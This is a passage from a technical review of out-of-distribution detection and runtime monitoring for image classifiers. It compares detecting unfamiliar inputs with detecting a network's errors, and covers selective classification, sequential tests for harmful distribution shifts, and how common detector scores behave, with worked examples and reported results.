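| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The model was 99.8% accurate on undistorted pictures before the extra training and 99.2% after it. The right-hand column shows that most distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, so the network loses accuracy largely because it hasn't learned to use that information. The exact size of the loss matters less, because the team chose the maximum distortion strengths so that either people or a smaller network could only guess.

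The LAION-C paper argues that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, partly because models are less accurate on it. That reason would be circular as evidence that accuracy falls on unfamiliar data. The paper also reports the distance from LAION in a network's feature space, which doesn't depend on accuracy. It was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

The team tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2024 that also accept text. The distortions were difficult for these models too, and for people. Nineteen participants classified distorted pictures in 11,400 trials, looking at each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model clearly beat the best participant on three distortions and roughly matched them on the other three, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had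 easily outperformed networks in such tests.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) changed the training data instead of the test. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, as renditions such as sketches and paintings, or as ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort other LAION images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of about 57 million images and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual test sets.

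| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP's accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher than with the random sample. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. CLIP's success with sketches therefore came mostly from training on renditions. Adding natural photographs also improved accuracy on renditions, but far less efficiently.

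An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 201 million images and removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training picture was. After retraining, accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among ImageNet-trained networks, it would have fallen to about 14%. The 2024 study explains much of the difference. In a training set pruned further, to remove images similar to any of six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions. A model can therefore recognize many of the test sketches without training on close copies of them, if it has trained on other drawings.

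These checks require access to the training data, which the developers of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have not published. Nobody outside the companies can therefore check whether a given distortion or style was in the training data, or whether it counts as OOD for these models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) avoids the problem by grading distortions by how much they lower people's accuracy. For instance, halving a picture's contrast changed people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, whereas one mild form of scrambling did not. This gives a common scale for all models, but it measures how hard a picture is for people, which may differ from how unusual it is for a model.

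The same difficulty applies to language models, though researchers can still hold data back from a smaller component trained on top of them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. On held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.997. When the team left one entire source out of training and tested on that source, its AUROC was 0.912. The left-out prompts were unfamiliar to the classifier, but Llama may have trained on similar text.

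### Distance from the training data

Error often rises, on average, with distance from the training data, as it should if unfamiliarity causes the loss of accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the features of a separate CLIP model to find the most similar LAION image for each test sketch, then grouped the sketches by similarity. CLIP classified 35% of the least similar sketches correctly and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data. To check that similarity itself mattered, they removed between 50 and 150 million images from a training set of about 200 million and trained again. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

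Chemists and materials scientists also need to know which substances a model can handle, a range they call its applicability domain. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024), the average error of models that predict numbers generally rose with dissimilarity from the training data. When the predictions were sorted into bins by dissimilarity, a single cut-off perfectly separated the bins with acceptable error from the others in 16 of 20 cases.

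Distance from the training data is a much weaker guide for single inputs. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that distance and error are related only on average, so an input close to the training data can have a larger error than one far away. If a monitor rejected the least similar group of sketches, about a third of the rejected answers would be correct, and if it accepted the near-copies, about 31% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If we draw one sketch from each of these groups and CLIP gets exactly one right, it will be the more familiar one in about four cases out of five. Similarity would be less informative for most pairs of sketches, because these are the two extreme groups.

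Yu and colleagues tested ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy on a whole dataset without labels, using 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods use the model's outputs, and few directly measure distance from the training inputs. ATC, for example, counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold set on familiar data. COT measures the distance between the labels the network predicts for the new data and the correct labels of familiar data. The team ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is complete reversal. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

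| OOD data | ATC | COT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Wildlife from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Faces of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | −0.92 | 0 |

The methods work best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers mostly used to test them. Yu and colleagues also found that one method became less effective as corruption grew stronger. The last row shows that a large loss doesn't require very unusual inputs. In the CelebA training pictures, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair, so networks learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. They confidently classify blond men as not blond. COT ranks the networks almost in reverse order on these pictures. Even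 a correlation near 1 would only help an engineer choose the best of several networks, because the engineer couldn't use it to predict how many points that network will lose.

The evidence gives reason to expect some loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, but it does not support the survey's prediction that a network will perform poorly after any shift. Some of the tissue classifiers lost almost no accuracy at the new hospital, while other networks lost anywhere from a few points to nearly everything they had learned. Engineers therefore have to measure the loss for each network and each kind of change.

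## Unfamiliar inputs and inputs the network gets wrong

Because networks often give correct answers on unfamiliar data, a monitor that rejects all unfamiliar inputs will discard some correct outputs. It will also accept the network's errors on familiar data. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it rejects wrong outputs. In their view, OOD detection is a substitute for this task, and researchers adopted it because they believed that a network gives correct answers on the kinds of data it was trained on.

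### The model scope

Let f be a trained network and Ω a function that gives the correct answer for every input. The model scope is the set of inputs on which f is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Inputs outside this set are out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect OMS detector would reject every wrong output and accept every correct one.

The ID set, D_ID, depends on the training data and the chosen definition of OOD, but not on the network. If engineers retrain the network from different starting values, D_ID stays the same, but the network's scope, D_f, will probably change. A runway picture taken at dusk can be inside one network's scope and outside another's, even if both networks were trained on the same images.

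Some unfamiliar inputs are inside the model scope because the network still handles them correctly, as when it finds a runway in fog. Rejecting these inputs reduces availability. The network can also get a familiar input wrong, for example by misplacing the box in a clear daylight picture. Such an input is outside the model scope, and accepting it is dangerous. If the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new classes, only this second case can occur, because the network cannot classify them correctly.

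The model scope is unambiguous only where the correct answer is clear. Guérin and colleagues consider it unambiguous, unlike the fuzzy boundary of the ID set. But one of their objections to OOD benchmarks is that nobody can say whether an extremely brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog, and the same doubt affects Ω.

Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs in service:

| Inputs | Correct outputs | Errors |
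|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 873 | 27 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 40 | 60 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs. It stops 60 of the 87 errors, or 69%, but lets the other 27 through and discards 40 correct outputs. Even so, the error rate among accepted outputs falls to 3%, compared with 8.7% without a monitor.

A detector that is worse at identifying OOD inputs can be a better monitor. Suppose another detector flags only 65 of the unfamiliar inputs, and the network gets 55 of those wrong. It also mistakenly flags 35 familiar inputs, and the network gets 15 of those wrong.

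| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors accepted | Correct outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OOD detector | 60 | 27 | 40 |
| Imperfect OOD detector | 70 | 17 | 30 |
| Perfect OMS detector | 87 | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect detector stops more errors and discards fewer correct outputs, but it would rank lower in any OOD benchmark.

The result also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they make up 1% of inputs instead of 10%, and the error rates stay the same, there are about 6 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 30 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector then stops only about 17% of the errors.

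### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the two tasks differ on real pictures. They used three collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar pictures, and three contained adversarial versions. They tested the resulting 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 test cases.

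The researchers knew which pictures they had labelled OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejects, and its precision, the share of its rejections that are errors. For pictures of new classes, precision is always 1 because every answer the network gives is wrong. The median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these cases the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial pictures. Precision was also lower for these, because the networks classified many of them correctly.

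The recall for new classes depends partly on how many pictures of new classes the test includes. If a network makes 700 errors on 10,000 familiar pictures and the test adds 10,000 pictures of new classes, a perfect OOD detector stops 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If the test adds 1,000 pictures of new classes instead, the detector stops 1,000 of 1,700 errors, or 59%. A system that rarely receives pictures of new classes would therefore benefit less than the median suggests.

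The team then compared six real monitors on how well they detected OOD inputs and, separately, on how well they detected errors. For five of them, the team used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which engineers would not know in advance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, needs no threshold. It draws boxes around the internal features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside the boxes.

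The monitors' rankings depended on whether the task was to detect errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs. The advantage of ReAct, a technique that caps unusually large internal values, was also clearest for errors. An engineer who chose a monitor based on the OOD results could therefore pick one that is worse at detecting errors.

Engineers should also fit a monitor differently if its target is errors. Networks usually misclassify a few of their own training pictures; the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 got 127 of 50,000 wrong. These pictures are familiar, so an OOD detector should accept them, but an OMS detector should not treat them as examples of safe inputs. They often have unusual internal features, and a single one can stretch a box over a large region that contains no correctly classified picture. Removing them before fitting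 takes almost no effort. When Guérin and colleagues did this for a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its mean recall of errors over the 54 cases showed a small but consistent gain, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, though there was a slight but statistically significant decline.

### Selective classification and failure detection

Researchers studied how to reject probable errors long before the term "OOD detection" existed. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In the field now called selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer, and researchers describe the result with two numbers:

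coverage = P(accept)

selective risk = P(wrong | accept)

Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. In the example above, both OOD detectors have a coverage of 90%, but the selective risk is 3.0% for the perfect detector and 1.9% for the imperfect one. The imperfect detector is therefore the better monitor at this coverage, which we could not tell from how well each detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

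*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes how Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks. They ranked inputs by the network's top probability and chose a threshold with a proven limit on the selective risk. If the threshold is fixed beforehand and the network makes no errors on 300 accepted test inputs, its error rate on accepted inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. Like the result of an ordinary accuracy test, this limit holds only for inputs from the tested distribution.

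*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that work on OOD detection, misclassification detection and selective classification often starts with the same aim of filtering out a classifier's wrong predictions. The fields then evaluate their methods differently, and a method from one can do badly in another. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compared scores on wildlife photographs and Amazon reviews. Scores designed for OOD detection, including ViM and KNN, performed poorly at selective classification, while scores calculated from the network's class probabilities did better.

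Many errors happen on ordinary inputs near the border between two classes. For example, a classifier may give a typical photograph of a small, fluffy animal a 51% probability of being a cat and 49% of being a dog. A monitor that measures distance from the training data will accept the photograph because it is typical, even though the classifier's answer is little better than a guess. The two probabilities show this uncertainty, but they may not show that an object is unfamiliar if the network confidently classifies it as a cat.

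A monitor may therefore need both kinds of evidence. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) concludes that the best strategy has to trade off detecting misclassified inputs against separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. No score is best in every case, and *ShiftGuard* cites benchmarks in which the outcome depended on both the classifier and the score.

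### Definitions based on performance

Some researchers keep the word "distribution" but define it by what the network gets right. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines an in-distribution image as one drawn from the distribution of images on which the network's prediction meets human expectations. This is close to the definition of model scope. Under it, a detector should reject a familiar image that the network misclassifies and keep an unfamiliar one that it classifies correctly.

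Valentin defines "out-of-distribution" relative to a whole training procedure. The argument starts with a picture of a runway with an eagle in one corner. If no training picture contains an eagle, this one could not have come from the training distribution, yet a good network should still find the runway. Valentin objects to calling the picture "close enough" to the training data, because that is extremely difficult to define for pixels.

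Valentin instead imagines training many networks by the same procedure, with different random seeds, resampled training data or slightly different designs. An input is in-distribution if it meets three conditions:

- A correct answer exists. A photograph of a cat fails this condition if the task is to predict the aircraft's approach angle.
- The networks' estimates of their own uncertainty are very likely to be reliable for such inputs.
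- The networks' predictions are close to one another.

Under this definition, the eagle does not make the input OOD if all the networks still detect the runway. An input is OOD if one network gets it right but the others disagree, even though the input is inside that network's model scope.

Engineers can run several networks on the same input at runtime and check whether they disagree, without knowing the correct answer. Strong disagreement shows that at least some of the networks are wrong. Agreement doesn't prove they are right, because similar models can make the same mistake. Valentin gives the example of models that can only draw straight boundaries. If they are trained on the same data, they will generally agree even on inputs very far from it, whether or not the true boundary is straight there. Kang and colleagues observed networks drifting towards the average training answer on unfamiliar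 inputs, and networks that all do this could agree for a similar reason.

The condition on uncertainty is harder to check. A network's uncertainty estimates are reliable if, for instance, about 90% of the true values fall inside its 90% ranges, which can only be checked over many inputs. Valentin estimates from a simulation that a test needs about 10,000 examples per group to allow a 10% margin of error and wrongly fail a reliable model less than 1% of the time. Engineers could collect that many pictures taken at dusk, but not of a situation they have not foreseen.

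### Testing whether a shift does harm

Guérin and colleagues note that engineers could detect a decline in accuracy over time by applying the accuracy-limit definition of OOD to successive groups of inputs, but they consider this a different problem from OOD detection. Statisticians have developed tests for this problem that check only whether the network's errors have increased, not whether the inputs look unusual.

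Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the risk, meaning the average penalty for errors, by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Let R_S be the risk on the training distribution and R_T the risk in service. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

Before deployment, engineers use labelled test data to calculate an upper bound U on R_S. In service, they update a lower bound L on R_T whenever new labels arrive, and the test raises an alarm when L > U + ε. Suppose the network got 10% of 1,000 test inputs wrong, U is 12.5% and the tolerance ε is 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds when L, the lower bound on the error rate in service, exceeds 17.5%.

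The lower bound has to allow for repeated checking. If a bound has a 10% chance of being wrong in a single check, it is more likely to be wrong at some point when engineers recalculate it after every input, because each check can cause a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so if no harmful shift occurs, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen δ. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the kind of shift, and the distribution may keep changing during the test.

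In their experiments, many visible changes were harmless. They altered images of handwritten digits in several ways, including blurring the image, drawing a zigzag line across it and moving the digit slightly. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. They also added three strengths of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and tested a classifier that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The set should omit the correct label at most 10% of the time. Only the heaviest fog consistently raised the omission rate by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points.

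The test needs correct answers for at least some of the inputs seen in service, though they can arrive late. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace these answers with a second model that predicts how large the first model's error will be. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. Their version of the test raises an alarm when the share of inputs with a high predicted error grows too much.

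To try this out, they trained models on tables of data, such as house prices, after removing most examples of some kind. They then gradually brought those examples back, which produced 7,273 shifts. Given the true errors, a test for a rise in the average error detected harm in 1,218 of the shifts (17%), and a test for a rise in the share of large errors detected it in 2,971 (41%). Every shift brought in data that had been rare or absent in training, but by either test most were harmless or did too little harm to detect, so an alarm for every shift would usually have been unnecessary.

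The second model can predict a high error for an input whose actual error is small. The label-free test controls false alarms only if the share of such inputs is no larger in service than on the earlier labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their experiments. But the second model could also fail on a new kind of input, and without labels nobody would notice. On census data from different US states and years, the test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

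Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider such assumptions difficult to validate. Their method, presented in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. The true labels correct the bias in the predicted ones, so the guarantee against false alarms does not depend on how good the predictions are. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, one labelled and 15 unlabelled at each step. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

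The delay of 160 steps corresponds to 2,560 pictures, and the researchers had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Part of the delay comes from averaging the risk over the whole period of service. If a network makes 5% errors on its first 10,000 inputs and 50% afterwards, the overall average passes 10% only after another 1,250 inputs, even if every correct answer is known. Engineers can react faster by repeatedly starting new tests, but then the chance of a false alarm at some point is no longer limited to δ. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more.

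*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes another label-free method, which tracks disagreement between models. It raised few false alarms on harmless shifts. Operators can use all these methods to decide when to retrain a network or take it out of service, but a pilot can't use them to decide whether to trust the box in the current image.

### Reasons to keep unfamiliarity as a target

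A monitor can't compare an output with the correct answer at runtime, since a system that had the answer would not need the network. For this reason, Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical". Researchers can still count the errors when they test monitors on labelled data. The boundary of the ID set is also unknown at runtime, so a monitor has to rely on an imperfect score whether it is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or inputs the network gets wrong.

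Checking for unfamiliar inputs separately from network errors does help with diagnosis. Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine just the input or related sensor data. They call methods that use the network's internal values or outputs OMS monitors, because an anomaly there could come from a strange input or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one. If a check of the image alone finds abnormal brightness, an engineer knows to inspect the camera or the lighting.

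Tests based on errors are also limited to the failures someone has collected. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters when engineers set the threshold, testing 24 monitors against nine threats, again consisting of new classes, altered pictures and attacks. The monitors worked best when the data used to set the threshold included examples of the threat they later faced. Having such examples is unrealistic for a safeguard against unforeseen problems, and the researchers conclude that earlier evaluations may have been too favourable.

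Adding examples of the eight other threats did not reliably help. When each option used its best procedure, thresholds set on familiar data alone did better on one overall measure and equally well on another. Dang and colleagues suggest that the varied threats spread the scores of both correct and wrong outputs too widely. The choice of measure also mattered. In early trials with a popular measure, the threshold was so strict in 116 of 864 cases that the monitor rejected every input.

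This is a reason to be cautious about any reported error rate, but not to prefer OOD benchmarks. Their unfamiliar data is also limited to what someone collected, and they leave out errors on familiar data, which researchers can easily count.

Another reply is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Suppose the network in the earlier example chooses among ten classes, and that on unfamiliar inputs it either recognises the object or guesses at random. To get 40 of 100 right, it must recognise about 33 and guess correctly on about 7 of the other 67, so luck would explain only a small part of its success. Luck would explain even less of the runway detector's success, because a random box would hardly ever overlap the true one closely enough to count as correct. A more serious possibility is that the network gets the right answer from a shortcut, such as the colour of the surrounding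 fields, that will fail at the next airport.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to detect this from the network's internal values. Using LARD 2.0 images from two simulators and two satellite services, they trained a network to locate four points on the runway, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, 78% of them content, to check whether the network has found enough of the features that matter. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set.

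They too use the term "out-of-model-scope", but for images in which the network has not found enough of these features, whether or not its answer is right. A correct answer reached without enough of them is therefore out of scope by their definition but in scope by that of Guérin and colleagues. The opposite disagreement can also occur, because a network could recognise all the right features and still place the points more than two pixels off. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of that size can shift the calculated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres.

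The strongest reason to reject unfamiliar inputs is that nobody has measured how often the network gets them wrong. Yang and colleagues allow for this by counting as OOD the inputs to which a developer does not want the model to generalise. The 40 correct outputs that a perfect OOD detector discards seem wasted only to someone who already knows they are correct. A monitor that can't distinguish them from the 60 errors has to accept or reject all 100 together.

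The better choice depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of an error for a group of inputs, C_e the cost of accepting an error and C_r the cost of rejecting a correct output. Rejecting the group is cheaper if

p > C_r / (C_e + C_r)

If accepting an error is ten times as bad as a needless rejection, the limit is about 9%. The monitor should then accept the familiar inputs, which the network gets wrong 3% of the time, and reject the unfamiliar ones, which it gets wrong 60% of the time. When p is unknown for a group of inputs, a cautious engineer may assume it is above the limit and have the monitor reject the group until someone has tested the network on such inputs.

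After such a test, the measured error rate can replace the assumption. Dario and colleagues' runway detector failed on 20% of the ordinary test images and 29% of those with the heaviest artificial fog. If accepting an error is three times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the limit is 25%, so the monitor should accept the ordinary images and reject the foggy ones. If it is twice as bad, the limit is 33% and the monitor should accept both. If it is ten times as bad, the monitor should reject both, unless it has a more precise way to tell errors from correct outputs.

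## What detectors built from the classifier measure

Most published detectors calculate their score from the classifier they monitor, so they need no second network. The classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Four widely used scores rely on either the logits or the features. Researchers use these scores to decide whether an input came from the training distribution, but each measures something else.

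### Four scores for three classes

Suppose a network sorts pictures into planes, cats and trucks using only three features, which respond to wings, fur and wheels. Its last layer outputs these features unchanged as the logits, which keeps the arithmetic short. Let z be the features and ℓ_c the logit of class c.

The maximum softmax probability is the top-probability score that Hendrycks and Gimpel used in their benchmark:

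max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The maximum softmax probability measures how far the top class is ahead of the others, and a detector treats an input with a low value as unusual. The value depends only on the differences between the logits, so it can be high for an input that resembles none of the classes. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise a top probability of 91%.

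The energy score also uses the logits, but it measures their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c)

Large logits give an input a low energy, and inputs with a high energy count as unusual. The logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues that this sum hides useful information, because familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, which partly cancel. In its example, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

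*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) shows that exp(−E) can serve as an unnormalised probability density for the input. But adding the same constant to every logit changes this density without changing the classification or the gap between −E and the correct class's logit, which is the only thing ordinary training penalises. Training may well lower the energy of training pictures, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports, but it doesn't require other inputs to have higher energy.

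The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix S that describes how much the features vary around these averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that variation:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A gap of 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 counts as much as a gap of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), repeats the calculation at every layer and combines the results with fitted weights.

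The nearest-neighbour score from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) doesn't assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. It scales the features to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

‖z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎/‖z₍ₖ₎‖‖

This shows how sparse the training data are around the input's features.

In the table, each class averages 6 on its own feature and 0 on the other two. The features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the stored training examples lie at the class averages.

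| Picture | Logits (plane, cat, truck) | Top probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 5, 1 | 0.98 | −5.0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Cat on a truck | 0, 5, 5 | 0.50 | −5.7 | 26 | 0.77 |
| Dog | 0, 6, 1 | 0.99 | −6.0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Striped cloth | −3, 3, −2 | 0.99 | −3.0 | 22 | 0.85 |

All four scores rate the dog as more familiar than the cat. To sort the three training classes, the network only had to learn that cats have fur, and dogs have fur too. The picture of a cat on a truck shows two training classes, but three of the scores rate it as much more unusual than the dog. The striped cloth's logits are each 3 lower than the dog's, so its top probability is the same, but the other three scores mark it as unusual.

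### Overlapping features and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 classes for planes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a similar test, an even smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

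Training did little to teach these networks what a dog looks like, so they are easy to fool. But the problem also affects networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three collections of OOD pictures. The top-probability score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so about two thirds of the OOD pictures passed as in-distribution. Energy and two other logit-based scores also averaged above 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit-based scores tested performed close to chance.

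They report an even higher FPR@95, about 95%, for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and then tested on sentences from image captions. A score with no information would be expected to give the same value. However, the caption data have the same three possible answers as the training data, so under the new-class definition the model should accept them.

### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

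Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty (which training class is correct) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input came from the training distribution). Logit-based detectors use label uncertainty as a substitute for OOD uncertainty. Yet label uncertainty is high for the cat on a truck, which is a familiar input, and low for the dog, which is unfamiliar.

Like the cat on a truck, many ImageNet pictures fit several classes. The team selected such pictures using labels from human annotators. The networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet pictures, and logit-based scores separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A monitor that rejects uncertain predictions would therefore often reject these familiar pictures. Whether that is a mistake depends on the task, since a classifier that must choose one label can't give a complete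 answer for them.

### What the features can reveal

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because its formula uses those features badly. To measure each cause, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from pictures labelled as familiar or OOD, then tested it on held-out pictures from the same collections. If the oracle has an AUROC of 0.90, they treat the remaining 0.10 as error that no feature-based detector can remove.

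This is only an estimate, because a curved boundary might separate pictures that a linear one can't. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) provides some evidence that the difference is small. It reports average AUROCs of 0.989 for a linear rule and 0.991 for a small network, both fitted to the features of ImageNet classifiers.

The oracle also did better than ordinary detectors because it used the features that mattered. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the combinations that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. Engineers would need to know the OOD data in advance to choose the right combinations.

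Lee and Kang measured how much a detector depends on being fitted with pictures from the OOD dataset used in the test. They fitted each rule twice, once with pictures from that dataset and once with pictures from only the other OOD datasets. They didn't use the test pictures for fitting in either case.

| Familiar data | Linear rule, same OOD dataset | Linear rule, other OOD datasets | Score with no fitting to OOD data |
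|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting to the wrong OOD data gave worse results than fitting to none. Lee and Kang attribute much of the loss to the rule learning which classes a particular dataset resembles. To test this, they took the distances from a picture to the class averages and gave a linear rule 13 numbers derived from them. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell by 11 points when the OOD dataset changed. It fell by only 2 points when they sorted the distances first, which hid the class each belonged to.

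Part of the success of Li and colleagues' oracle comes from recognising a specific dataset, so only some of the gap between it and a detector is room for improvement. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on other data. Poor results can also come from mistakes in a benchmark. The same paper found a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as OOD, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

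### Tests of the proposed remedies

Li and colleagues examined several of the usual improvements and argue that such changes don't solve the problem, because the network still learns only to distinguish its training classes.

Outlier exposure, which Wang and colleagues also tested, adds a penalty for confident answers on unrelated pictures:

loss = loss on familiar pictures + α · loss on outliers

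The weight α was 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed, for example through blur or fog. A method with this effect could improve the landing camera's monitor but make the runway detector worse in fog.

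How well detection works also depends on which outliers are used to test it. In *AOE* (2026), a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.999 against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but only 0.767 against CIFAR-10.

Bayesian methods and ensembles use many plausible versions of a network instead of one. Their total uncertainty has two parts, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the picture. For example, two networks might both assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "truck" for the picture of the cat on a truck. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which network is right. If one network assigns 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "truck", the average is still 50% each, but the uncertainty is epistemic. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs.

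Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, because it shrinks as training data accumulate, but OOD inputs don't disappear. They tested a Bayesian last layer that sorted ImageNet features into planes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

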